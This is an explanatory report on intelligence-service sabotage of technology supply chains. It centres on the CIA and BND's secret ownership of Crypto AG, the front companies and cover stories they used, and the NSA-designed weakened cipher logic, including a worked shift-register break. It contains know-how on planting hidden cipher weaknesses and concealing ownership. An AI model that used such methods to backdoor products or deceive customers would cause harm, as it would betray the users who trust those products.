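# Crypto AG, the Farewell Dossier and other sabotaged technology supply chains

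## What it means to sabotage a supply chain

A supply-chain compromise is tampering with a product, or controlling its maker, before the product reaches its user. Intelligence services have done this since at least the 1950s, mostly to other governments. The best-known case is Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher-machine maker that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned together from 1970. Other cases involve industrial technology, nuclear parts, telephones, pagers and software.

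In the early 1980s, the Irish government paid Crypto AG more than £900,000 for an encryption device and manuals to keep its messages to embassies secret, according to security sources quoted in The Irish Times' *Ireland unwittingly used CIA encryption equipment in 1980s*. "The view at the time was the Swiss made the best equipment," a former official at the London embassy recalled in The Irish Times' *Ex-diplomats 'always knew' Britain intercepted Irish communications*. The newspaper did not name the model, but the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed the cryptologic of several Crypto AG machines of the period. The cryptologic is the part of a cipher machine that produces the key stream, the sequence that scrambles the message. One desktop model, described in Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-570*, ran an algorithm that the NSA had written with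 a hidden weakness. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history based on CIA and BND documents, lists Ireland among the European countries whose traffic became "readable", the services' word for encryption they could break.

Ireland was then negotiating with Britain over Northern Ireland, in talks that led to the Anglo-Irish Agreement of 1985. On 7 May 1987 a member of the Irish parliament asked the foreign minister about allegations that British signals intelligence was intercepting the London embassy's messages, even though the cipher equipment had cost almost £1 million. The minister's written reply, in the Oireachtas' *Irish Embassy Communications* (1987), gave no details but said the minister was satisfied that the department could reach its missions "in a secure manner".

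Several of the diplomats told The Irish Times that they had always assumed the British were listening. They used couriers for anything truly sensitive out of Northern Ireland, and sometimes they wanted the British to overhear them. "We kept using our technology but we knew it was compromised," said Michael Lillis, one of the negotiators. An office can keep using a suspect machine for years because it has nothing better, which lets eavesdroppers continue reading its messages.

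### Four ways in

Official definitions cover most of a product's life. The glossary entry for *supply chain risk* from NIST, the US standards agency, takes its wording from the American defence authorization act for 2011 and covers design, manufacturing, distribution, installation and maintenance. *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's catalogue of attack techniques, covers only what happens before the final consumer receives the product, but it includes tampering with software updates. Because each update is a new delivery, the two definitions cover nearly the same stages for software.

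NIST's newer glossary entry for *supply chain attack* defines the attacker as an adversary who exploits vulnerabilities in the target's supply network. This fits an adversary who breaks into a supplier better than one who owns it, as in the case of Crypto AG. The definition therefore needs to include control of the maker.

An intelligence service that owns the manufacturer can influence hiring, design and sales, and the product then reaches every customer through ordinary trade. But the service also has to run a business and deceive its workforce. Most of Crypto AG's staff were unwitting, meaning they did not know that an intelligence service was behind their work. A front company is a firm that trades openly while a hidden owner of this sort directs it.

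Altering a product's design requires less control than owning its maker, which can stay independent as long as someone with influence over the design cooperates. In the 1980s the NSA discovered that Türkiye planned to order more Aroflex machines, a secure Philips model reserved for NATO, than it needed, and to use the surplus for its own diplomatic traffic. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA, Philips and a Dutch intelligence service then made a special version for Türkiye. It looked like a genuine Aroflex but was a modified civilian model, which the services could break with enough computing power. A backdoor is a hidden property like this one, which lets whoever knows of it defeat or steer a system that otherwise works normally. Control of the design and ownership of the company often go together, but control of the design can come first. The NSA delivered its first cryptologic for an electronic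 Crypto AG machine in March 1965, five years before the CIA and the BND bought the company.

Interdiction, or altering goods in transit, needs no help from the maker. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes the agency's routine. Staff intercept a shipment of servers or routers on its way to a target and divert it to a secret location. There, employees of the agency's Tailored Access Operations unit open the boxes and install "beacon" implants, which later contact the agency's covert network. They then repack the goods and send them on to the buyer.

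The article's example is equipment bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. One implant made contact after several months. The staff had expected access to Syria's internet backbone, and found that the country's mobile phone network also used it. This gave them records of who was phoning whom and from where, and later a way into the records of other networks in the region. The author ranks such operations among the unit's most productive. They also take manual work, because someone has to know where each shipment is going and reach it in time. The Intercept's *Core Secrets*, which draws on other NSA documents, suggests that clandestine agents in the field may do some of the intercepting and implanting.

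The remaining method is to plant goods where a thief or smuggler will take them. A government that cannot buy something openly will steal it or go through middlemen. Because it has to keep this secret, it cannot ask the manufacturer for a test certificate or a service visit, and it will hesitate to complain. The CIA reportedly used this method in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet KGB acquire doctored technology. The method also spares honest customers, at least when the thief keeps the goods, whereas a manufacturer that the saboteur owns may sell weakened machines to dozens of countries, including friendly ones.

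*Supply Chain Attack Patterns*, a catalogue by Reed, Miller and Popick for American defence programmes, lists what an attacker might insert: hardware, software, firmware (the built-in code that runs a device) or system data. Most of these could arrive by any of the four routes, so finding the flaw in a device does not show who put it there or when.

### Listening and sabotage

The American definition of supply chain risk covers both an adversary who wants to "surveil" a system and one who wants to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" it, though the two aims diverge in practice.

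An intelligence service that wants to eavesdrop through a product needs it to work well enough that customers trust it with secrets, so the service ends up paying to fix the product's faults. Crypto AG's first electronic machine, the H-460, used encryption logic from the NSA and had many faults. The Italian Army ordered 280, received 82, and sent them all back because of these faults. The German cipher authority had to hire Siemens to redesign part of the machine.

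When customers grow suspicious, the eavesdropper also has to repair the encryption or risk losing them, even though the repair makes their messages harder to read. When Egypt complained in 1978 about another model, the NSA supplied a replacement that was stronger than the original but still breakable with more computing power.

A saboteur needs the product to fail at some point, and when it does, engineers take it apart and ask where it came from. Spectacular damage may therefore end the operation on the day it succeeds. If the saboteur instead spreads the damage across small faults that pass for poor workmanship, the operation probably lasts longer but does less harm. Anyone who is also using the device to eavesdrop loses that source of intelligence by wrecking it.

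Spying and sabotage can start with the same step. The newer NIST definition covers giving an adversary the ability to access or disrupt a system in the future, and an implant in a national backbone seems to fit. The Syrian example in the NSA article involves only collection, but such access could in principle serve either purpose. The two aims conflict later, when someone has to decide whether to give up the access by using it for sabotage. A listening operation that ran for decades is therefore weak evidence about how long sabotage could stay hidden.

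### Questions and grades of evidence

Every case raises the same questions: whether the intelligence service could carry out the sabotage and at what cost, how long the sabotage lasted, and how anyone found out.

Sabotaging a supply chain costs money, and it can also endanger employees who don't know about it. In *Operation Rubicon*, Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring ask what duty of care the CIA and the BND owed to such employees when they travelled to customer countries, where the authorities might discover that the machines had been sabotaged. One salesman spent nine months in Iranian custody.

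The length of a sabotage operation depends on which event is counted as its end. Ireland bought its Crypto AG machine in the early 1980s, a parliamentarian raised doubts in 1987, the CIA kept the company until 2018, and the public learned in February 2020 who had owned it. The end could be the first customer's suspicion, the first press report, proof of ownership, or the operators' withdrawal, and the resulting dates can be decades apart. Discovery is similarly hard to define, because suspecting a machine is very different from showing what is wrong with it.

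The answers also differ in how well supported they are. Some rest on documents, some on participants' accounts, and some on allegation alone. The Irish episode contains all three. *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) describes the documentary evidence that the CIA and the BND owned the manufacturer: a leaked 96-page CIA history and an oral history compiled by German intelligence officers. The CIA history also names Ireland among 62 countries that bought the company's equipment. Unnamed security sources confirmed the Irish purchase to The Irish Times and gave its price and rough date. The claim that Britain read Irish cables through this particular machine during the negotiations is an inference. The CIA history describes the agency sharing other customers' traffic with the British, but the documents do not detail what it took from Ireland, and Britain had its own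 listening stations in any case.

Documents also need careful reading, even when they are authentic. The Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the Swiss parliament's oversight body for the intelligence services, obtained the CIA history from Switzerland's own service. It had no doubt that the history was authentic, but it reported in *Affaire Crypto AG* (2020) that the passages on Switzerland were often imprecise and in places plainly wrong. American officials had written the history after 2000, and the Swiss investigators presumed that these officials had recorded in good faith what they heard from the liaison officers for Crypto AG and others. A genuine document may therefore be a secondhand record of participants' accounts, more reliable on what the CIA did than on what it believed about other people.

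Official statements are weaker evidence than they appear. The Irish minister's assurance of 1987 is a genuine document, but it doesn't establish whether the cipher was safe. Kornbluh notes that the CIA and the NSA routinely answer requests for such records by saying that they can neither confirm nor deny that the records exist. They would presumably give the same answer about an operation that never happened.

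### The selection problem

The known cases are only those that were exposed, which distorts any statistics drawn from them. Suppose outsiders discovered four of ten operations, after two, four, six and eight years, while the other six each ran for thirty years and ended undiscovered. Anyone studying the known cases would find that operations last five years on average and always end in discovery. The average across all ten is twenty years.

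The hidden operations may include failures as well as successes. Suppose there were ten more that nobody ever mentioned, and that came to nothing within weeks because the buyer chose another supplier or the crate got lost. The true average would drop to about ten years, while the four known cases would look the same. Successes may even leak more readily than failures, since they involve more people and more documents. Few officers write histories of failed deliveries, but the CIA wrote about Crypto AG at length and called it the intelligence coup of the century.

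The Crypto AG case nearly went unproven. A historian writing in 2010 would have had plenty of testimony but no proof of who owned the company. Swiss federal police investigated it in 1994 and 1995 and closed the inquiry without establishing its ownership. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had held reliable information about the ownership since the autumn of 1993 but did not pass it on. The Délégation des Commissions de gestion considered it lucky that the relevant files survived, in a disused protected installation. Between 2011 and 2014 the Swiss service was still destroying papers from its exchanges with foreign partners.

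Crypto AG is widely studied, but there may be other cases like it. Dobson and colleagues name four German companies that also developed encryption technology under BND control: AEG Telefunken, ANT, Rohde & Schwarz and Tele Security Timmann.

An exposed case shows some of what is possible. If one operation lasted twenty years, another could too, and if a disgruntled engineer gave one away, another engineer could do the same. But we can't infer the average duration or success rate of these operations from such cases.

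### The parts of an AI supply chain

An AI system also has a supply chain, with some parts that a cipher machine lacks. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the NSA and agencies in six other countries lists training data, the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Training data is the text, images or other material that the system learns from. Training produces the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves, which a developer can share as a file. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) treats the weights as a separate component from the training data and the model's architecture. Software libraries are ready-made code that developers use to train and run models, much of it written by strangers. Chips do the computing. A hosted service keeps the model on the supplier's computers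 and answers requests through a programming interface, so the customer never possesses the model.

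## How the CIA and West German intelligence came to own Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune from the US Army. During the Second World War, an American typewriter factory built about 140,000 of his M-209 cipher machines, which were hand-cranked devices for encrypting messages in the field. The deal earned him about $1.8 million after tax. Sales fell after the war, and in 1947 he sold only 54 machines. Tired of Swedish taxes and export rules, he moved to Zug in Switzerland, where he opened Crypto AG in 1952.

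Hagelin's next design, the CX-52, worried the Americans. They could read the traffic of most governments outside the Soviet bloc, largely because those governments used his older machines. The CX-52 moved its wheels irregularly, which defeated the existing methods for breaking his machines.

Most public information about the American response comes from the leaked CIA history and its German counterpart. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) dates the CIA text to 2004 and the German oral history to 2008. Miller's source let The Washington Post read everything but insisted that it publish only excerpts. The founders of Crypto Museum advised the reporters on technical matters and wrote their own account from CIA and BND papers. Outsiders cannot check the original documents where this account differs from the Post's.

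Some separate evidence supports the account of the early years. The National Security Archive (2020), a research centre in Washington, points to the papers of William Friedman, the American codebreaker who dealt with Hagelin. Kornbluh notes that the NSA posted some 7,600 documents about Friedman's career in 2015, including censored versions of his letters to Hagelin.

### From withholding machines to designing them

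Friedman and Hagelin had been friends since the 1930s. Over dinner at a Washington club in 1951, they agreed that Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, and older, weaker ones to everyone else. He would receive up to $700,000 for the lost sales. Nobody signed anything, and Friedman's superiors rejected his drafts of the agreement because they did not trust Hagelin. Hagelin behaved as if he had a deal anyway. He passed on details of his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. The following year he promised the Americans first refusal if he ever sold the company.

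Intelligence officers call this a denial operation, meaning one that keeps good equipment away from certain buyers. It costs the seller money, and it works only if no other company supplies those buyers. Siemens, the German electronics company, did supply them. Dobson's *Operation Rubicon: Germany as an intelligence 'Great Power'?* (2020) quotes Hagelin's 1956 complaint to Friedman that it was "no fun" to lose business this way. The West German government was letting Siemens sell one-time-tape equipment, which is unbreakable when used properly, to any country outside the Soviet bloc. According to Crypto Museum, Hagelin covertly sold 347 CX machines to forbidden countries in 1957, as unsold CX-52s piled up. That figure is hard to reconcile with Miller's account, which says Hagelin kept to the agreement from the outset.

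The CIA nearly bought the company in 1959 for $2 million, but accountants valued it at less and the NSA withdrew its support. On 10 November 1960 the agency and Hagelin signed a licensing agreement instead. He could sell anything to NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland, and a chart governed all other sales. Crypto Museum puts his payment at $600,000 plus $75,000 a year, while Miller puts it at $855,000 plus $70,000 a year. Crypto Museum also records extra compensation after 1963, when the NSA tightened the list, and this may explain part of the difference.

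The CIA also paid $10,000 a year towards sales in countries that might be unprofitable but where the NSA wanted weak machines in use. By then the Americans were paying Hagelin to place machines as well as to withhold them. He persuaded Brazil to swap secure CX-52s for a readable version. The agencies also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different advice on using the machines safely.

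The Americans had been slow to ask for control of the design itself. According to Miller, Friedman had ruled out asking Hagelin to let Americans doctor his machines because he was convinced Hagelin would think that went too far. But according to Crypto Museum, Hagelin himself suggested in 1953 that the NSA design the cryptologic of the CX-52. The Americans gained control of the design in the mid-1960s, when Crypto AG moved to electronics. Its engineers had almost no experience with circuits, so the company needed outside help to survive, and the NSA supplied the cryptologic for its first electronic machine in 1965.

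Under denial, a country that the list barred from newer models knew that it was getting an older one and could shop elsewhere. Once the NSA was designing the new machines, the same country could buy Crypto AG's latest product and believe that it had the best on the market, while its messages remained readable. The CIA had not planned for this when it signed the licence, and its historian treated it as a bonus.

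### The purchase

Hagelin was by then in his seventies, and the CIA feared that he would retire, die or sell to someone else. In January 1967 an official of the French cipher bureau offered to buy Crypto AG jointly with the Germans. On 23 January Hagelin called his CIA case officer and asked for an urgent meeting.

Two years of hesitation followed. In early 1969 Wilhelm Göing of the West German cipher authority, the ZfCh, flew to Washington to ask whether the Americans wanted to join the purchase. The NSA refused to have the French involved and at first did not want to take part itself. It changed its mind in September, when Hagelin reported that the Germans meant to go ahead. The CIA and the BND then agreed to buy the company in equal shares and to exclude the French. The BND could not fund its half from its own budget, so it asked Siemens to provide the money and become the co-owner. Siemens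 backed out in December 1969, and the chancellor's intelligence coordinator raised the money instead.

Hagelin sold Crypto AG on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs, payable in three instalments. A memorandum of 12 June gave the CIA its half. Miller and Kornbluh convert the price to $5.75 million, and Crypto Museum converts it to about $7 million. A dollar bought about 4.3 francs in 1970, so the lower figure fits the sale price. Seven million dollars would be about 30 million francs, the top of the range the Germans had mentioned in 1967.

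### Hiding the owner

Hagelin had already done much to conceal who owned Crypto AG, for tax reasons. Since the early 1950s, a Liechtenstein holding company had owned it through bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates and don't name the owner. A local law firm, Marxer and Goop, fronted for the holding company and declined to discuss its clients' affairs.

The BND used more intermediaries to hide the ownership. A German trustee firm, Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft (DTG), bought Hagelin's rights with money from the federal property office, which the BND often used as cover. The property office then passed the ownership papers to the BND, which transferred half to the CIA without telling the trustee. The law firm received an annual fee, according to the German history, "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance". The lawyers therefore presumably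 knew there was a secret, even if they did not know what it was.

Different people needed different stories:

| Audience | Cover story |
|---|---|
| Marxer and Goop | The trustee firm DTG was the owner |
| DTG | The German federal property office was the owner |
| French and Swedish intelligence | Siemens was the owner |
| Motorola's chief executive | Siemens was the owner, and the CIA and NSA supplied designs |
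| Crypto AG's engineers | Outside designs came from Siemens, as a consultant |

Siemens had declined to buy, but it agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked. The story was believable because Siemens and Crypto AG had formally agreed in 1955 to divide up the market, and Hagelin had talked in 1957 of selling to Siemens. After 1970 Siemens also provided an advisory board in return for 5% of Crypto AG's sales, and the chief executive who took over in 1976 came from Siemens. An employee or journalist who looked into the ownership would find Siemens and might well look no further.

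Designs reached the factory through the same arrangement. The ZfCh gave its instructions to Siemens, whose advisory board passed them to Crypto AG. NSA and CIA staff posed as consultants from a cover firm called Intercom Associates and advised Crypto AG either directly or through Motorola. From 1974, Motorola built NSA algorithms into electronics for Crypto AG, and the US government covered any losses. Only one member of Crypto AG's new board, Sture Nyberg, knew of the CIA's involvement. The CIA and West German intelligence set company policy at their own meetings, and the CIA ran its side from a secret base in Munich.

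### What the owners got

For some years the operation paid for itself. Sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million (about $19 million) in 1975. The services split the profits and spent them on other operations. According to the German history, the BND handed over the CIA's share in cash in an underground car park.

According to the papers, by 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and without Crypto AG it would have read an estimated 29% or less. By about 1980 it could read 96% of intercepted traffic from the electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced, compared with 50% from the CX-52 and 7% from new machines made by Gretag, an independent Swiss rival.

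The gap between 96% and 7% is the best evidence that the rigging made the difference, since the same codebreakers used the same computers on both makers' traffic. These are the operators' own figures, though, and they leave out messages that nobody intercepted and don't measure how much the messages were worth. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, and a sale did not guarantee any intelligence. Nigeria took a large shipment, but two years later it had produced no intelligence, and a company representative found the machines in a warehouse, still in their original packaging.

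Iran gave the best results of any target, with 80 to 90% of its traffic readable. Crypto Museum reports that the Americans decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988 alone. Miller gives the same number for the whole Iran-Iraq war of 1980 to 1988, and describes the messages as intercepted. The yearly rates differ almost eightfold, and only publication of the CIA history would show which account is right.

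Some evidence also suggests that the histories credit Crypto AG with intelligence successes that did not come from its machines. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) notes that most of the people who wrote them were not closely involved in the codebreaking. According to a 2009 BND document, Iran used Crypto AG machines for its messages about the murder of a former prime minister in Paris in 1991, but a Dutch intelligence source told Jacobs that the Iranians had used a hand cipher, which several services broke. Miller, drawing on the leaked papers, lists Libya among the leading customers of 1981, but Dutch codebreakers said the Libyan traffic they saw came only from Gretag machines. The percentages for each type of machine are less prone to this error because they do not depend on matching a famous event to a particular device.

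### The rival they could not control

Gretag sold highly secure machines to the same governments as Crypto AG. A BND officer writing in 2011 called Gretag the biggest danger to the operation. Customers who distrusted Crypto AG could buy from Gretag instead, as Libya did. To keep the others, Crypto AG cut its prices, and its hidden owners ran smear campaigns against Gretag equipment. Crypto AG also bribed officials, and one executive flew to Riyadh with ten Rolex watches in his luggage.

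The NSA and the CIA tried repeatedly from the 1970s to buy Gretag, but its owner, the chemical company Ciba-Geigy, did not want to give up a profitable business. In 1987 the Swiss equipment maker Ascom seemed about to buy Gretag, and the partners let Crypto AG form a joint venture with Ascom to block the sale. The American company AT&T bought Gretag in 1991, at the CIA's urging according to Crypto Museum, though Gretag had just sold its bank-encryption business to another firm that the CIA secretly owned. In 1995 Gretag passed to a company founded by two former NSA employees, and by 2004 it no longer existed.

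Crypto AG had most of the world market, 70 to 80% outside the communist countries by Jacobs's figure, but customers who distrusted it could still buy from any competitor whose equipment was not compromised. The services therefore tried to gain influence over any firm that wanted to sell cipher equipment, and offered those that cooperated help with algorithms and export licences. When the CIA discovered in 1987 that Australia's signals agency did not control the Australian firm RanData, it ordered Crypto AG to cancel a planned joint venture.

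### Allies as partners and as targets

The partners had agreed at the start that all NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland could buy secure machines. The NSA kept excluding allies: Spain, Greece, Italy, Türkiye, Portugal and eventually Belgium. The BND objected, and one of its officials complained that for the Americans "in the world of intelligence there were no friends". According to Jacobs, the partners never settled their dispute over Türkiye, so the Americans turned to Philips for the weakened Aroflex. The Dutch security authority helped them and hid the work from the Netherlands' own codebreakers for several years.

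Meanwhile, other countries learned of the operation. The Americans briefed Britain without telling the Germans, which caused a crisis of confidence between the partners in 1973. Sweden found out through Hagelin and later through Swedes who worked for Crypto AG. Miller writes that Israel and Switzerland also knew of the operation or received intelligence from it.

An internal BND paper confirms that friendly states received technical details of the rigged machines but did not learn who owned the company. Denmark, Sweden and West Germany began a signals intelligence alliance in 1976, which the Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. Its members named it Maximator after the beer they were drinking near Munich. The BND told its partners how the rigged algorithms worked, and each country had to find its own way to exploit the weakness.

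Jacobs revealed the alliance in 2020, based on accounts from three independent Dutch intelligence sources and supported by booklets from its meetings. That July, a German newspaper published further evidence, a handwritten note by a BND employee. *A unique note from the BND about European SIGINT alliances* (2020) is about this note.

Belgium, a NATO member outside the Maximator alliance, bought weakened machines, so both the Maximator countries and the English-speaking services could read its messages. This weakens the claim that the BND protected its allies. Maximator may also have helped Britain in the Falklands War of 1982. A Dutch source told Jacobs that a specialist from the Netherlands had travelled to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to explain Argentina's Crypto AG machines. A BND author was sure that the British got the method for reading them from the Americans. Both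 accounts could be true, since GCHQ may have asked all its partners for help and used the first answer it received.

### The Germans leave, and the company ends

By the early 1990s the BND wanted to sell its share of Crypto AG. Profits had disappeared, reunified Germany had more to lose from a scandal among its European partners, and Iran's arrest of a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 had made exposure seem imminent. The BND and the CIA signed terms in December 1993, and the shares changed hands on 30 June 1994. The CIA paid about $17 million for the German half, roughly six times what the BND had paid for it.

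The terms entitled Germany to a continued share of the intelligence, and the CIA says it kept its word. But a BND officer recalled that the Americans altered some of the algorithms so that the Germans could no longer read messages encrypted with them, and that only Swedish help kept his service from losing access. Meanwhile, the Swiss foreign intelligence service was gaining access. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the German text of the Swiss parliamentary inquiry, describes how the service collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the weak machines itself. It later secured this knowledge with American consent.

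By the mid-1990s Crypto AG would have gone bankrupt without money from the US government. The CIA kept it going because many customers, especially poorer ones, never got round to replacing their machines. The CIA history ends in 1995, apart from a remark that the operation was "alive and well" at the turn of the century. The date of the agency's exit therefore comes from current and former officials, who told Miller it left in 2018, when the owners split up the business. Managers took over the Swiss part, and Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, bought the international part and the brand. The officials estimated the proceeds at $50 million to $70 million. The remaining shell of Crypto AG went into liquidation and disappeared in October 2019.

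The liquidation was handled by the successor to Marxer and Goop, the firm that had helped hide the sale to the CIA and the BND 48 years earlier. Linde said he never learned during the negotiations who the shareholders were.

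## How the cipher machines were weakened without customers noticing

Crypto AG's main machines encrypted a message by adding a key stream to it, one character at a time. In an electronic machine both are strings of bits, ones and zeros, and the machine adds them without carrying, so 1 + 1 gives 0. If the message is 0110 and the key stream is 1011, the machine sends 1101. The receiver's machine has the same secret key, so it produces the same key stream and adds it to 1101 to recover 0110.

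Nobody can break a cipher whose key stream is truly random, never used twice and as long as the message. One-time tape works this way, but someone has to deliver the tape. A cipher machine instead calculates its key stream from a short key, so its security depends on whether an outsider who learns part of the stream can work out the rest.

Outsiders often learn part of the key stream. Diplomatic telegrams tend to open with the same titles and greetings, and a codebreaker who guesses the opening can add it to the intercepted text to get the key stream for those characters. If the key stream starts again after 1,000 characters, the same fragment also deciphers the text from character 1,001. A short cycle also helps a codebreaker who can't guess the opening. Adding together two stretches of intercepted text that share a key stream cancels it out and leaves the two messages added together, which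 people can separate by trying likely words.

A key stream with a long cycle can run for a long time without repeating and still be predictable. One that counted upwards, for example, would never repeat, but anyone could continue it. The NSA's designers weakened the machines by giving them key streams that had long cycles but could be predicted.

### Rigged manuals and the CX-52M

The mechanical CX-52 had six wheels, each with a ring of pins that the operator set to active or inactive. The pins determined how far the printing wheel turned for each letter. Crypto Museum's *Hagelin CX-52* lists 12 available wheels, with between 25 and 47 positions. Ideally, no two wheels in a machine should have sizes that share a common factor. Wheels with 4 and 6 positions, for example, return to their starting positions together after 12 steps, while wheels with 5 and 6 positions take 30. The most secure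 standard version had wheels with 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47 positions, all prime numbers. If each wheel had moved one place per letter, the machine would have repeated itself only after about 2.8 billion letters.

In that version, however, the wheels moved irregularly, by zero to five places at a time. This had worried the Americans, but some settings produced a short cycle. Users could easily choose such a setting by accident, so the US Army and NATO never adopted the machine.

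Operators relied on the manual for safe settings. According to Crypto Museum's *Exploitable weaknesses in a cipher system*, the doctored manuals gave guidelines for "proper" use that led to a short cycle. This left no trace in the hardware, so an engineer who took the machine apart would have found a sound design.

The evidence about particular manuals is weaker. Surviving copies differ, as the agencies had intended. In 1963, for example, the French military police received a manual with more advice on safe use than other customers got. But their machines also had non-standard parts, which could explain the difference, and Crypto Museum says only that some manuals "may have been rigged".

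Peter Jenks, a mathematician at the NSA, weakened the machine itself by altering the CX-52 so that it always produced a long cycle whose movement he could predict. Crypto AG sold the altered machine, the CX-52M, as an improved and more secure model, and customers immediately ordered it in quantity. Crypto Museum dates the change to 1965 and says Hagelin knew about it and kept quiet. A customer who measured the cycle would have found a real improvement, because Jenks had removed the one fault that careful users knew about.

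### A shift register worked by hand

Jenks next had to do the same with electronics. The basic component was the shift register, a row of cells that each hold one bit. At each step, the bits move one place to the left, the leftmost bit drops out as output, and a new bit enters on the right. In a linear feedback shift register, the new bit is the sum of the bits in certain cells, again without carrying.

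Take a register with four cells, in which the new bit is the sum of the two leftmost cells. Starting from 1000, it runs like this:

| Step | Register | Output | New bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 0001 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 3 | 0010 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 4 | 0100 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 5 | 1001 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 6 | 0011 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 7 | 0110 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 8 | 1101 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 0 |

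The register outputs 100010011010111 and then repeats. Fifteen steps is the longest cycle possible with four cells, because they can hold 16 patterns and one of them, 0000, produces only zeros. A register with L cells can run for at most 2ᴸ − 1 steps before repeating, so each extra cell roughly doubles the maximum cycle.

Suppose a codebreaker has recovered the first eight bits of this key stream, 10001001. The codebreaker knows that the register has four cells but not which of them feed the new bit. The variables c₁ to c₄ represent the cells from left to right, each equal to 1 if its cell counts towards the sum and 0 if it doesn't.

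The first four output bits, 1000, are the register's starting contents. The fifth is the first bit that the register calculated. Only the first cell held a 1 at that point, so the fifth bit equals c₁, and since that bit is 1, c₁ = 1. The register then held 0001, and the sixth bit is 0, so c₄ = 0. Next it held 0010, and the seventh bit is 0, so c₃ = 0. Finally it held 0100, and the eighth bit is 1, so c₂ = 1.

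The codebreaker now has the whole rule and can calculate every later bit. The same reasoning works for a register of any length. One with L cells has L unknown starting bits and L unknown connections, so 2L consecutive bits are enough, provided that no shorter register could have produced the same output. A register with 100 cells, producing a billion bits a second, could run for some 40 trillion years without repeating itself, but 200 consecutive known bits, or about 29 characters of seven-bit text, would still be enough to work out its rule.

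### Combining registers

Designers therefore run several registers and combine their outputs with a nonlinear function, which multiplies bits together as well as adding them. The codebreaker's equations then contain products of unknowns, which makes them much harder to solve. Designers can also make the registers move irregularly. The cipher for DECT cordless telephones uses both techniques. *Cryptanalysis of the DECT Standard Cipher* (Nohl, Tews and Weinmann, 2016) reconstructs it from a chip and a patent.

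A good combination of shift registers can be very strong, so a customer had no reason to distrust a machine for using them. But with each added part, a saboteur has another place to hide a weakness. It can be in the choice of connections, the mixing function, the way the secret key initially fills the registers, or a relationship between parts that all look sound separately.

Jenks explained in general terms that a "clever crypto-mathematician" could design a circuit whose output looked endlessly random but repeated at intervals short enough for the NSA's computers to crack. His words appear in the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of Miller's article. Crypto Museum's *H-460* describes the result a little differently, as a "more or less predictable" sequence. A hidden short cycle and a long but predictable one are different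 faults, and only the circuit's design would show which one the machine had.

The NSA needed some such shortcut to break the H-460, because the operator entered a basic key of 25 letters. That allows about 2¹¹⁷ combinations, far too many for any computer to try. Either the circuits used much less of the key than the operator typed in, or their structure let the codebreakers avoid a full search.

After Italy and Egypt complained in 1976, Crypto AG refitted the machines with a stronger algorithm, but the NSA could still read the messages. Each country got its own variant, hand-wired in copper, with connections that were hard to trace. A country could therefore no longer use its own machine to decipher a neighbour's messages, and a weakness that one customer found would presumably not transfer directly to the others.

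### Software and the HC-500 series

The HC-500 series, introduced in 1977, moved the algorithm into software. This made it easy to supply readable and unreadable versions, because two customers could own the same model with different code in its memory chips.

Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-520* gives the cycle of the portable model as about 2¹⁸⁰ steps. Jenks intended the algorithm to last for at least 20 years, but in 1979 a Crypto AG engineer found that 100 characters of known text were enough to break it. The NSA supplied a fix, and a fuller redesign followed in 1981. The redesign withstood the engineer's kind of attack and doubled the basic key from 10 letters to 20, which raised the number of possible keys from about 2⁴⁷ to 2⁹⁴. Customers comparing brochures would have seen the longer key, but according to the museum, the redesign was as weak as its predecessor for the NSA and the German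 codebreakers.

### A key in the opening signal

The CSE-280, a voice encryptor from the early 1970s that Crypto AG developed with West Germany's ZfCh, had a much cruder weakness. The receiving machine could only decrypt a transmission if it was at the same point in the key stream as the sender's machine, so the sender's machine began each transmission with a synchronising signal, the preamble. The preamble contained the secret key in disguised form, and anyone who knew where to look could reconstruct the whole key.

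Hiding a key in the signal lets an eavesdropper decrypt calls without a supercomputer, but it's risky because every call transmits the evidence. Crypto AG's chief developer worked out the trick within a few years, and Syria noticed it in 1976.

The CSE-280 doesn't fit Miller's statement that the NSA never programmed the devices to "cough up their encryption keys", unless the Germans introduced its weakness, as the ZfCh's part in the design suggests.

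The weakened Aroflex for Türkiye leaked information through its preamble more subtly. Some redundancy in the enciphered preamble produced a slight bias. Codebreakers had to solve a set of equations repeatedly to exploit it, and the Dutch navy's experts helped develop a special chip to do this. Crypto Museum stresses that most backdoors of the period worked this way, making a break possible for someone with the right mathematics and equipment rather than acting as a master key.

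### What outsiders have been able to check

Wessel (2021), in *The Hagelin Cryptographers C-52 and CX-52*, describes how the many models of these mechanical machines differ. *Ciphertext-only cryptanalysis of short Hagelin M-209 ciphertexts* (2018) presents a method that recovers the wartime machine's settings from as few as 500 intercepted letters, where earlier methods needed at least 750. The M-209 was weak without any sabotage, though, so this result doesn't help explain what the NSA did later.

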